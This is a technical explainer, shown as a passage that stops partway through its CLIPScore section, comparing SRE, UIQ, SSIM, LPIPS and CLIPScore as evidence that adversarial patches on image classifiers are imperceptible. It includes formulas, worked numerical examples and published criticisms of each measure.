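# Measuring the imperceptibility of adversarial patches: SSIM, UIQ, SRE, LPIPS and CLIPScore compared

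## What an imperceptible adversarial patch is and what there is to measure

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker has changed so that a vision model gives a wrong answer. It is one kind of adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. Many patches are easy to see, but since about 2020 some researchers have published patches that they call invisible or imperceptible. They support this claim largely with similarity scores computed from the clean image and the altered one. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) reports five such scores: SRE, UIQ, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIPScore. Whether a good score means that people cannot see the patch depends on what the score computes and on the definition of "imperceptible", which varies.

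### From faint changes to patches

Work on adversarial images began with changes too faint to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the interest to a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues. Slightly shifting the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph in a well-chosen direction changes the classifier's label, although the two photographs look the same to a person. These attacks may typically change every pixel but must keep each change within a limit, ε. With ε = 16/255, no colour value on the usual 0–255 scale may move by more than 16 levels.

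In a patch attack, the attacker may change only one region of the image, but may give the pixels there any value. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the new picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. VGG16 is the victim model, the model the attacker wants to fool. The attack was targeted, meaning that the attackers had chosen "toaster" in advance; an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

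Dutta and Zhang write the altered image as

x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where x is the clean image, an array of W × H pixels with C colour channels (three for an ordinary photograph), and x̂ is the altered image. The mask m is an array of the same size that holds 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. The array δ holds the patch's own pixel values, and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Where m is 0, the second term vanishes and the clean pixel stays. Where m is 1, the first term vanishes and the pixel from δ takes its place. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used the same construction, though one line of their text has a minus sign where their algorithm has a plus.

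The area share a is the fraction of the image's pixels that the patch covers:

a = (number of pixels with m = 1) / (W × H)

Dutta and Zhang put an 84 × 84 pixel patch into 224 × 224 pixel images, so the patch covers a = 7,056 / 50,176, or about 14%, of each image. Karmon and colleagues put a 42 × 42 pixel patch into 299 × 299 pixel images, which covers about 2%.

The formula replaces pixels, but some attacks add noise to them. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) uses x + N ⊙ M, where N is the noise and M is the mask. For a single known image the two forms are interchangeable, because replacing x with δ is the same as adding δ − x. They are not interchangeable for a printed sticker, because it covers whatever lies beneath it.

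How visible a patch is depends on the difference m ⊙ (δ − x) and on where in the picture that difference falls. If δ equals x inside the mask, x̂ is the clean image, and Dutta and Zhang start their optimisation from that point. This account assumes that δ stays within the range a screen can show. Karmon and colleagues ran some of their experiments without that condition and had to rescale the resulting patches to print them as pictures.

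### Why a limit on each pixel is not enough

No single value of ε separates changes that nobody can see from changes that everybody can. Gilmer and colleagues grant that people cannot tell the images apart when the limit is small enough, but the limits that attacks use can be too large for that. At ε = 16/255, two neighbouring pixels that started out equal can end up 32 levels apart, which looks like grain on a clear sky.

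The limit ε applies to the largest change at any pixel, which is the L∞ norm, one of a family of distances called Lp norms. L0 counts the changed values, L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance. All of them depend only on the sizes of the differences between the two images, so they stay the same if the differences move to other positions or change sign. Suppose one copy of a photograph is ten levels brighter throughout, and in a second copy each pixel is randomly ten levels brighter or darker. Ignoring clipping, the two copies are equally far from the original by every Lp norm, but the first looks like a slightly longer exposure and the second looks noisy.

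Closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can alter what a person sees even though the change is small in the norm.

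For patches, the most important omission is visual masking, the tendency of texture to hide changes that would be visible on a smooth surface. Dutta and Zhang build their attack on it. They place the patch where the picture is busy and the victim model is easy to disturb, penalise changes more heavily where the surroundings are smooth, and set no upper limit on the change at any pixel. In their study, 28 observers correctly picked out these patches 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for patches from a rival method that kept every change within 16/255. The comparison shows that patches can satisfy a common pixel limit and still be easy to see. It does not establish that the less visible patches contain larger changes, because an attack with no upper limit may still make small ones.

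### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

In the strictest sense, a patch is imperceptible if an observer comparing the clean and altered images side by side cannot tell which is which. Gilmer and colleagues call this an indistinguishable perturbation, and they allow for degrees because an attacker may benefit from a change that people notice only some of the time. The result also depends on the observer, since someone with ten seconds and no reason to be suspicious will miss differences that a motivated examiner finds in a minute.

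Outside a laboratory, the observer seldom has the original image for comparison. In a weaker sense, then, a patch is imperceptible if a person who sees only the altered image notices nothing wrong with it. A patch that slightly changes the appearance of a plain wall could meet this definition even if the change is noticeable when the two images are side by side.

Some authors call a patch imperceptible if it looks natural, even though anyone can see it. In *MVPatch* (2023), Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe an intruder who carries a patch disguised as a Van Gogh painting past a surveillance camera, and they assess their patches with a naturalness score and surveys of human opinion. Brown and colleagues had already disguised a patch as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign. They also suggested that people who notice a patch may take it for art, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*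 (2019) accordingly calls their patch visible "but arguably inconspicuous". A disguised patch needs more area. According to Karmon and colleagues, Brown's plain patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, while the disguised one had to cover about 35%.

Finally, "imperceptible" can mean that an automatic detector does not flag the patch. This depends on the patch and the detector, not on whether people can see the patch. Dutta and Zhang ran several attacks against six defences that try to find or remove patches. Observers spotted the pixel-limited patches 94.5% of the time, but the patches still fooled the victim model in 95.7% of cases after the image had been processed by DIFFender, a defence that locates a suspicious region and restores it. Against another defence, SAC, the same attack succeeded in only 11.6% of cases.

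All five scores are full-reference measures, which means that they compare an altered image with its unaltered original. They can therefore directly address only the side-by-side sense of imperceptibility, which involves the same comparison. If people cannot tell the two images apart even with both in view, they will hardly notice the patch in the altered image alone. However, an altered image can score poorly and still raise no suspicion when seen alone. The comparison is not relevant to a natural-looking patch, such as a painting held in front of a coat, because the painting looks very different from the coat it covers. Zhou and colleagues do use a distance between images, but they measure it between the patch and the picture that it should resemble. Detectors work without the original and may respond to patterns that people cannot see, so even a perfect model of human vision would not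 predict their output.

Researchers disagree about how much strict imperceptibility matters for security. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and they found no compelling case. A less visible change could still help, for instance by giving the attacker deniability or more time before discovery. Dutta and Zhang argue that conspicuous patches lead to defences that exploit their visibility, and they cite face recognition, much of which operates on digital images, as a setting where a hidden patch would matter. Both positions can be right, because an attacker may prefer a hidden patch without needing one.

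### From visible patches to claims of invisibility

Brown and colleagues made no effort to hide their basic patch, arguing that many models run without a person checking each input. Karmon and colleagues, whose title includes the word "visible", aimed for a patch small enough to leave the main object uncovered. Later work tried to blend the patch into its surroundings, and Dutta and Zhang list stickers on traffic signs, patterned eyeglass frames, realistic stickers from generative models and translucent overlays as examples. Others aimed for complete invisibility, including Bai and colleagues, whose patches *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) describes as difficult to detect. Dutta and Zhang say that these earlier attempts were limited to untargeted attacks, and that their own method produces a chosen wrong answer with a patch that people rarely find.

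The claim of invisibility in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows what a similarity score can and cannot support. Their method finds the pixels that contribute most to the classifier's answer and changes them slightly. On ILSVRC2012, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the altered images had an average SSIM of 0.99 against the originals, where 1 means identical. Qian and colleagues took this as confirmation that the result was "perfectly imperceptible to humans", but they reported no test with human observers.

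Their own comparison suggests that a score of 0.99 is not enough by itself to show that a patch is imperceptible. They ran Brown's patch and LaVAN on the same collection and remarked that people can easily detect both, yet Brown's patch scored 0.90 and LaVAN scored 0.96. LaVAN even scored higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack (0.95), which spreads a faint change over the image and changed it far less in total (an L2 distance of 1.13, against 73.53 for LaVAN). An attack that altered only five pixels, with changes as large as the range allows, also scored 0.99.

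The changes in the 2020 result may also be too widespread to count as a patch. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny images have 3,072 colour values each, the method changed 2,333 values on average, or 76%. On ILSVRC2012 it changed about thirteen times as many values as LaVAN did, and the largest change was 0.08 of the full range. This is closer to the older method of faintly changing a whole image than to changing a small region with no limit on its pixel values. The changes may well have been hard to see, but for reasons that do not apply to a compact patch.

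### The five measures

Three of the measures that Dutta and Zhang report are statistical, meaning a fixed formula computes each score from pixel values. SRE, the signal-to-reconstruction-error ratio, compares the strength of the original image with the size of the error. UIQ, the universal image quality index, combines correlation, brightness and contrast into one number between −1 and 1. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure. For all three, a higher value means the images match more closely.

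The other two are learned measures, which use the internal features of a trained neural network. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a distance between the features of the two images, so despite its name, a lower score means the images are more similar. The "patch" in its name does not refer to an adversarial patch. CLIPScore compares the images using CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and a higher score means they are more similar.

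Dutta and Zhang compute every measure both over the whole image (the global score) and over only the attacked region (the local score). The choice between global and local can matter more than the choice of measure. LaVAN's patches have a global SSIM of 0.96 in the 2020 comparison but a local SSIM of 0.01 or less in the 2025 one, though the patches are also larger in the 2025 comparison.

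## How SRE, UIQ and SSIM are computed

SRE, UIQ and SSIM all start from the differences between the pixel values of the clean image and the altered one. SRE compares these differences with the mean brightness of the whole region it scores, while UIQ and SSIM work in small overlapping windows and use each window's brightness and texture. The same error can therefore give the same SRE on a clear sky and on an equally bright gravel path, but very different UIQ and SSIM values.

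### SRE

SRE is based on the mean squared error, or MSE. This is the average, over all n pixel values, of the squared difference between the altered value x̂ᵢ and the clean value xᵢ:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

SRE divides the square of the clean image's mean value, μ, by this error and expresses the ratio in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit:

SRE = 10 log₁₀(μ² / MSE)

At an SRE of 20 dB, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is a tenth of the mean brightness, and at 40 dB it is a hundredth. Doubling every pixel difference lowers SRE by about 6 dB. If the two images are identical, the MSE is zero and SRE is infinite.

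Dutta and Zhang took SRE from research on sharpening satellite images, in which a neural network fills in detail that a sensor recorded only coarsely. Bright scenes tend to have larger errors than dark ones because their pixel values are larger. Dividing by the mean brightness, μ, makes the errors comparable across scenes. An older measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), lacks this adjustment because it uses the largest possible pixel value (255 for ordinary images) instead of μ. For any one clean image, SRE and PSNR differ by a fixed amount, 20 log₁₀(μ/255), so they rank altered versions of that image in the same order.

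SRE therefore has the main weakness of the Lp norms, because it stays the same if the differences move to other positions or change sign. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, add that such measures ignore any relationship between the error and the original picture. SRE takes account of the picture only through its mean brightness. An MSE of 100 gives 14 dB where the mean is 50, 20 dB where it is 100 and 26 dB where it is 200.

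### UIQ

Wang and Bovik proposed UIQ in *A Universal Image Quality Index* (2002) as an alternative to adding up errors. It models any alteration to an image as a combination of a loss of correlation, a change in brightness and a change in contrast.

The calculation takes a small window of the clean image, x, and the window at the same place in the altered image, y. It needs five statistics:

- μx and μy, the mean pixel values of the two windows;
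- σx and σy, their standard deviations, which measure how widely the pixel values spread around the mean and so how much contrast or texture a window has;
- σxy, their covariance, which is positive if the two windows tend to be light and dark in the same places.

UIQ is the product of three terms:

UIQ = [σxy / (σx σy)] × [2μx μy / (μx² + μy²)] × [2σx σy / (σx² + σy²)]

The first term is the correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the light and dark parts of the two windows match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one window is a negative of the other. The second term compares mean brightness. It is 1 when the two means are equal and falls as they move apart, because a² + b² is larger than 2ab unless a and b are equal. The third term compares the standard deviations in the same way.

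The window is 8 × 8 pixels. It moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions.

According to the 2002 abstract, UIQ contains no model of human vision but shows "surprising consistency" with people's judgements. The formula also has a defect in smooth areas. If both windows are uniform, σx and σy are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. If only the clean window is uniform, the covariance is zero, so the score is 0 however faint the noise is.

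### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, repaired this defect by adding a small constant to the top and bottom of each term. SSIM has a luminance term l, a contrast term c and a structure term s:

l = (2μx μy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

c = (2σx σy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

s = (σxy + C₃) / (σx σy + C₃)

On the 0–255 scale, C₁ = (0.01 × 255)², or about 6.5, and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)², or about 58.5. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary", but report that other values made little difference in their experiments. They set C₃ to half of C₂, so that part of the contrast term cancels against part of the structure term. The product of all three is then

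SSIM = [(2μx μy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

With C₁ = C₂ = 0, SSIM becomes 4μx μy σxy / [(μx² + μy²)(σx² + σy²)]. This equals UIQ, because σx σy cancels when UIQ's three terms are multiplied together.

The 8 × 8 square window had left blocky patterns in the map of scores, so in the 2004 version Wang and colleagues replaced it with an 11 × 11 window that gives the most weight to pixels near its centre. As with UIQ, the score for an image is usually the average over all window positions.

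SSIM is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only when the two windows are identical. It can fall almost to −1 when one window is a negative of the other. Swapping the clean and altered images does not change SSIM, but it changes SRE if the two images have different means.

In any window where SSIM is not negative, UIQ cannot be higher than SSIM, because SSIM's constants move each of its factors closer to 1. UIQ also never exceeds SSIM in the scores that Dutta and Zhang report for five attacks and four victim models on ImageNet photographs. With VGG16 as the victim model, for example, their own patches have a local SSIM of 0.90 and a local UIQ of 0.86. The two measures are so closely related that agreement between them adds little evidence that a patch is invisible.

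### One error in three windows

A rearrangement of the formula shows what SSIM does with an error. Let M be the squared change in mean brightness, (μx − μy)². Let D be the variance of the pixel differences, σx² + σy² − 2σxy, which is the error that remains once the change in mean is taken out. M and D add up to the window's MSE, and

SSIM = [1 − M / (μx² + μy² + C₁)] × [1 − D / (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

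SSIM splits the squared error into two parts. It divides the part due to brightness by the window's brightness and the rest by the amount of texture.

Suppose a clean window has a mean of 100 and three different alterations each produce an MSE of 100, a typical error of ten levels. SRE is 10 log₁₀(10,000/100) = 20 dB in all three cases, but UIQ and SSIM differ from case to case.

| Alteration | Standard deviation of the clean window | SRE | UIQ | SSIM |
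|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 10 levels brighter | 20 | 20 dB | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 10 | 20 | 20 dB | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 10 | 2 | 20 dB | 0.07 | 0.40 |

When every pixel becomes ten levels brighter, the texture does not change, so D = 0 and M = 100. The brightness part has a large divisor, 100² + 110² + 6.5, so the score hardly changes.

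The noise has zero mean and is uncorrelated with the texture, so M = 0, D = 100, and the variance of each window rises by 100. In the textured window, the variance rises from 400 to 500, so SSIM is 1 − 100/(400 + 500 + 58.5) = 0.896. In the nearly flat window, it rises from 4 to 104, so SSIM is 1 − 100/(4 + 104 + 58.5) = 0.40. UIQ is calculated the same way, but without the 58.5.

### Visual masking

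The two noisy windows differ only in the texture beneath the noise. SSIM and UIQ approximate visual masking by dividing the error by the variance of the window, so the same noise lowers the score less where there is more texture. Wang and Bovik added equally strong noise throughout a photograph that included a face. The noise was easy to see on the face and other smooth areas but negligible in patterned ones. A map of the absolute errors was uniform, while the SSIM map was darker in the smooth areas, where the scores were worse.

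This imitation of human vision is crude, however. People see one part of an image hide another most effectively when the two are close in position, orientation and spatial frequency (how fine or coarse the pattern is). Variance does not capture these differences. If half of a window has the value 50 and the other half 150, the standard deviation is 50, although the window holds only two smooth surfaces and a single edge. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 then gives an SSIM of 0.98, compared with 0.40 on the nearly flat window. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the measure, reports this effect in computer-generated pictures. Around the outline of a trash can, SSIM was close to 1 in a fairly wide band, although the noise was just as strong there as elsewhere.

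SSIM divides by the local variance, so it penalises changes more heavily where the surroundings are smooth, and attacks that hide their changes in busy areas score higher. Dutta and Zhang's method penalises changes in much the same way. A high SSIM for their patches is therefore partly a result of how they designed the attack, and is not independent evidence that people cannot see the patches.

### Flat surfaces

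UIQ exaggerates errors on smooth surfaces. For example, when noise with a standard deviation of 1 level is added to a nearly uniform window with a standard deviation of 0.5, UIQ falls to 0.33, while SSIM is 0.98 and SRE, at a mean of 100, is 40 dB. Few people would notice such a change. In SSIM, the constant C₂ = 58.5 keeps the denominator from getting close to zero, so noise with a standard deviation well below √58.5, or about 8 levels, cannot lower the score much.

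The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared UIQ and SSIM with people's ratings of 344 compressed photographs and found that UIQ "does not deliver satisfactory results". They thought nearly flat regions were the main reason, but their version of SSIM also used a different window, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constants. Five years later, Wang and Bovik wrote that SSIM "usually works quite well" even with the constants at zero. Both statements could be true if most photographs contain enough texture to keep the formula stable. A wall or a cheek lacks that texture, so the formula can become unstable for a patch placed there, especially when the score covers only the attacked region.

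Uniform changes in brightness cause the opposite problem, because they barely lower either measure. Suppose the wall is again nearly flat, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker makes a square on it ten levels brighter. Every window wholly inside the square has an SSIM of 0.995, even though a person would probably see the whole square at once. Only the windows that cross its outline score much lower, about 0.73 for one centred on the edge.

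The score inside the square is high because Wang and colleagues wanted a measure of quality, and they argue that an error can be plainly visible without making a picture much worse. A change in overall brightness or contrast leaves the shapes of objects intact, and a simple adjustment can largely undo it. To demonstrate this, they altered a photograph of boats in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. The version with stretched contrast scored 0.917, although they call its difference from the original "easily discerned". The blurred version scored 0.705. This order may be right for choosing a compression method, but a visible change that scores above 0.9 is a problem for anyone claiming that a patch is invisible.

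### Criticism of SSIM and the case for it

*Understanding SSIM* contains the most detailed mathematical criticism of the measure. Wang, Bovik and their colleagues made the main case for it earlier, in their 2004 and 2009 papers, but some of what they wrote bears directly on the later objections.

SSIM's luminance term divides by the squared brightness of the window, so it is very sensitive to small changes near black. A uniform window of value 0 compared with one of value 2 gives an SSIM of 0.62, although the difference is hard to see. The same two-level difference between 253 and 255 gives almost exactly 1, and even 200 against 255 gives 0.97. Black against a very dark grey of 26 scores about 0.01, so black against white can score only slightly lower. *Understanding SSIM* includes a picture of the moon in which dark lettering that most people can hardly make out lowers SSIM more than a substantial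 change to the moon's surface does.

Wang and colleagues defended the luminance term by citing Weber's law, which says that the smallest brightness change people notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. If the altered mean is (1 + R) times the clean mean, and C₁ is small enough to ignore, the luminance term depends only on R. *Understanding SSIM* objects that Weber's law describes a spot seen against its background within one image, not the difference between two images. This objection is strong for uniform windows, which contain no background to compare with. It is weaker for noise on texture, where SSIM relies on masking, because the altered image contains both the noise and the texture that hides it.

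In ordinary photographs, the luminance term badly exaggerates brightness changes only in very dark areas. Making a window five levels brighter gives a luminance score of 0.81 if its mean was 5, but 0.98 if its mean was 20. A patch in deep shadow may therefore be less visible than its SSIM suggests. SRE has a similar bias because it also divides by the square of the mean. When the mean is 5, an error of five levels at every pixel gives an SRE of 0 dB.

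**Colour.** Software often converts a colour picture to grey before computing SSIM, by adding roughly 0.3 of the red value, 0.6 of the green and 0.1 of the blue. Many colours become the same grey. For example, a red of 200 and a green of 100 both become a grey near 60, so SSIM scores them as almost identical. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plain colours that differ visibly but score about 0.99. In another example, a red door and its matching shutters change noticeably, but SSIM stays high because the grey values are the same. The paper advises against using SSIM on colour images.

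Wang and colleagues found that including colour did not significantly improve their predictions for compressed photographs, but added that this "should not be considered generally true". Compression tends to damage brightness and colour together, but an attacker can change one without the other. Dutta and Zhang note that the standard Adam optimiser changes each colour channel separately and may shift a pixel's colour, whereas their method preserves it. A grey-scale SSIM could miss part of that difference. Computing the score separately for each colour channel would reduce this problem.

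**Fine patterns.** A uniform mid-grey image and a checkerboard of single black and white pixels can look the same from a normal viewing distance because the eye blends the squares, but their SSIM is 0.0036. Two such checkerboards, one with black and white swapped, may also look identical, but they score −0.9964. *Understanding SSIM* also tests a photograph, adding a checkerboard pattern of plus and minus six levels to one copy and the reversed pattern to another. The paper describes the difference between the copies as almost invisible, yet many windows have negative scores.

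*The SSIM Index for Image Quality Assessment*, a web page by Wang, Bovik and their colleagues, says that the best scale for SSIM depends on the resolution and the viewing distance, and recommends shrinking larger images first. For a 512 × 512 image, the rule is to average each block of 2 × 2 pixels, which would remove all three of these checkerboard patterns. The rule leaves a 224 × 224 image, the size in Dutta and Zhang's experiments, unchanged, so pixel-sized noise in such an image could lower SSIM even if viewers sit too far away to see it.

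In smooth gradients, the constants that stabilise SSIM can hide a complete reversal of structure. *Understanding SSIM* compares a gradient from black to white with its mirror image at several sizes. When the picture is 256 pixels wide, the structure term is 0.86, which suggests a good match. For the same content, it falls to −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16 pixels. Yet the paper argues that the smallest picture would be the least objectionable inside a larger scene.

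C₃, which is about 29, explains this. In the widest picture, the brightness changes by one level per pixel, so the variance within a window is only about 2 and the constant outweighs it. In the narrowest, the variance is several hundred and the constant has little effect. UIQ has no constants, so its correlation term would be −1 at all three sizes. On gently shaded surfaces, SSIM can therefore fail to detect a reversed gradient, while UIQ is too sensitive to trivial noise.

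Negative values also cause a problem in variants of SSIM that raise the structure term to a fractional power, because the result is not a real number. The standard form avoids this by using a power of 1.

Some researchers have questioned whether SSIM adds much to mean squared error (MSE), the measure it was meant to replace. According to *Understanding SSIM*, Dosselmann and Yang compared SSIM with an MSE computed in the same local windows and found that one predicted the other with an R² between 0.93 and 1.0, where 1 is a perfect fit. Horé and Ziou derived a formula that links SSIM to PSNR. *Understanding SSIM* cites these results as a reason to doubt that SSIM reflects perception, since MSE does not.

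The split into M and D shows that MSE and SSIM are linked, but they are not interchangeable. SSIM divides each error by a quantity that depends on the local picture, so the three windows above have SSIM values between 0.40 and 0.995 even though their MSE is the same. In a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues started with a noisy picture whose SSIM was 0.30 and searched for the pictures with the highest and lowest SSIM at the same MSE of 2,500. The best picture reached 0.93 and kept the original shapes very well, while the worst fell to −0.54 and had some light and dark areas reversed. Hardly anyone looking at these two pictures would judge them equally good, although their MSE is the same.

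The strongest evidence for SSIM comes from comparisons with people's ratings. In the 2004 test, between 13 and 25 people rated each of the 344 compressed photographs from "Bad" to "Excellent", and SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR, UIQ and a commercial model of human vision. The SSIM web page lists results for six public collections of rated images, with rank correlations from 0.77 to 0.95, where 1 means that SSIM puts the images in the same order as people do. The critics rely mostly on their own judgement of selected images on one calibrated monitor, and they accept that SSIM often finds the differences that people see. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Bovik co-wrote, says that SSIM still plays an important role in evaluating image and video compression.

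The ratings support SSIM as a measure of quality, particularly for compression damage across a whole picture. Participants in the 2004 test did not have to look for a small altered region or tell the altered picture from the original.

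## How LPIPS and CLIPScore are computed

LPIPS compares a trained network's internal features position by position, while CLIPScore reduces each image to one list of numbers and compares the lists. Both scores depend on what their networks learned in training, which can't be read from the formulas.

### LPIPS step by step

An image classifier processes a picture in layers. Each layer applies many small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a grid of values called a channel. A layer's features at a given position are the list of values there, one from each channel.

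Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compute LPIPS from these features as follows:

1. Pass the clean image and the altered image through the same network.
2. At each position in a layer, divide the features by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares), so that every list of features has length 1.
3. Subtract the altered image's features from the clean image's and square each difference.
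4. Multiply each squared difference by a weight for its channel, and add up the results.
5. Average these sums over all positions in the layer.
6. Do the same for several layers (five in AlexNet and VGG, two well-known classifiers) and add up the averages.

In symbols,

LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ Σ꜀ w (u − v)²

where u and v are the normalised features of the clean and altered images in layer l, at position p and in channel c. Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, and w is the weight for that layer and channel.

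Suppose a layer has only two channels, and at one position the clean image has the features (3, 4) and the altered image has (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, so they normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They now differ by 0.2 in each channel, and the square of that is 0.04. With channel weights of 0.5 and 0.1, this position contributes 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.024. If the layer has four positions and the other three are unchanged, its average is 0.006. If a second layer has an average of 0.010, LPIPS is the sum, 0.016.

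Identical images have an LPIPS of 0. LPIPS has no fixed maximum, because the weights set its scale. The formula squares the differences between the normalised features, so halving every difference divides LPIPS by four.

Zhang and colleagues print the equation with the weight inside the square, so the toy position would contribute 0.5² × 0.04 + 0.1² × 0.04 = 0.0104. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) puts the weight outside the square, as above. The two versions can produce the same scores, because any non-negative weight outside the square can be replaced by its square root inside. The choice matters only if someone uses published weights in the wrong version.

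If every weight is 1, LPIPS compares only angles, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 × (1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. In the toy case, the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the squared distance is 0.08. CLIPScore also uses a cosine, but only one for the whole image.

### The effect of normalisation

Normalisation removes the overall strength of the features and keeps only their proportions, so doubling all the features of one image changes nothing, as the second row of this table shows. The weights are again 0.5 and 0.1.

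| Clean features | Altered features | Contribution to LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.024 |
| (3, 4) | (8, 6) | 0.024 |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 0 |
| (30, 40) | (31, 39) | 0.0003 |

In the third row, the altered features are twice as strong as the clean ones, but the LPIPS distance is zero, as it would be for any alteration that strengthened every feature by the same factor. Real alterations rarely do this exactly, since doubling a picture's contrast does not simply double the output of every filter in a deep network.

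The last row shows an effect similar to visual masking. One feature rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, as in the first row, but the clean features are ten times as strong and the contribution is over 80 times smaller. If a busy texture produces strong features, the same change in those features counts for less than it would on a smooth surface. SSIM does something similar by dividing the error by the variance of the window.

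Like SSIM, LPIPS does not account for whether the texture and the change have similar orientation and fineness, because the length in step 2 includes every channel in the layer. A strong response to vertical stripes therefore reduces the effect of a change in a channel that responds to horizontal ones. The learned weights may compensate for some of this.

### The channel weights and the choice of network

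To learn the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 pixel image square and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version looked closer to the original. They computed the LPIPS distance from the original to each version, and a small auxiliary network predicted people's choices from the two distances. Training adjusted the channel weights to improve these predictions and left the classifier unchanged.

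After each training step, Zhang and colleagues set any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in one feature should not bring two images closer together. In the AlexNet version, just over half of the 1,152 weights ended at zero, including those for 51 of the 64 channels in the first layer and 71 of the 256 in the fifth. A change in a channel with zero weight affects the score only indirectly, through the length in step 2.

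They also retrained the whole network on the same choices. Compared with learning only the channel weights, this improved predictions for the kinds of distortion in the training set but worsened them for the output of real image-processing software. The training distortions included noise, blur, compression, small shifts, colour changes and the flaws of image-generating networks, but not adversarial patches, so the accuracy of LPIPS on familiar distortions may not carry over to patches.

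LPIPS has several versions, which Zhang and colleagues built on AlexNet, VGG and a smaller classifier, SqueezeNet. The versions have different features and weights, so an LPIPS of 0.1 from one may not be equivalent to 0.1 from another. Dutta and Zhang do not name the version they used.

Dutta and Zhang's results may indicate which version of LPIPS they used. MPGD, the rival attack that keeps every change within 16/255, produced patches with a local LPIPS of 0.32 when the victim model was VGG16, and between 0.19 and 0.24 for the three other victims. SSIM and SRE, however, were slightly better for the VGG16 patches. If Dutta and Zhang used the VGG version of LPIPS, the measure relied on much the same features that the attack was designed to disturb, which would raise the distance. This is only a guess, since a different network with similar filters could have the same effect. Papers should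 still name the network used for LPIPS, because the measure may overstate how visible a patch is when that network and the victim model share features.

### Do the features match human contrast sensitivity?

The features LPIPS uses come from networks trained to classify objects, so it is not obvious why they should predict how similar two images look to people. Zhang and colleagues found that the training task mattered less than expected. Networks trained to solve picture puzzles or predict missing colours did about as well as classifiers, but networks with random weights did little better than SSIM.

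Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) looked for an explanation in human contrast sensitivity. People detect faint stripes most easily when the stripes are of medium width, at roughly six to eight light–dark cycles per degree of the visual field. Tariq and colleagues showed several classifiers striped patterns of fixed contrast and recorded each channel's average response.

They gave each channel two scores. The first was high if the channel's response changed steeply with the fineness of the stripes, especially in the range that people see best. The second was high if the response depended strongly on the direction of the stripes, as it does for cells in the visual cortex. They ranked the channels by the product of the two scores. Distances computed from the highest-ranked channels matched people's judgements better than those from the lowest-ranked ones. This held for AlexNet, VGG-16 and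 other classifiers, and in three kinds of test, including one in which people said whether two images were the same.

The result suggests that LPIPS works partly because some channels resemble early human vision. It is also consistent with the many zero weights in LPIPS, since Tariq and colleagues warn that using more channels can make a measure worse. It is weaker evidence about masking, because testing masking requires a faint pattern on top of a stronger one, and this comparison used single patterns. The comparison also has to assume a viewing distance, because a network receives pixels, while human sensitivity depends on a pattern's scale in degrees of the visual field. All of these networks were classifiers, so the result may not hold for CLIP, which learned from captions.

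### CLIPScore as a measure of captions

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed CLIPScore to measure how well a caption fits a picture. Earlier measures compared a computer-written caption with several human-written captions for the same picture. CLIPScore needs only the picture and the caption, so Hessel and colleagues call it "reference-free".

CLIPScore uses CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. In ViT-B/32, the version Hessel and colleagues used, the image network divides a 224 × 224 pixel picture into a 7 × 7 grid of squares and produces an embedding of 512 numbers. The text network produces an embedding of the same size.

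For an image embedding v and a caption embedding c, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

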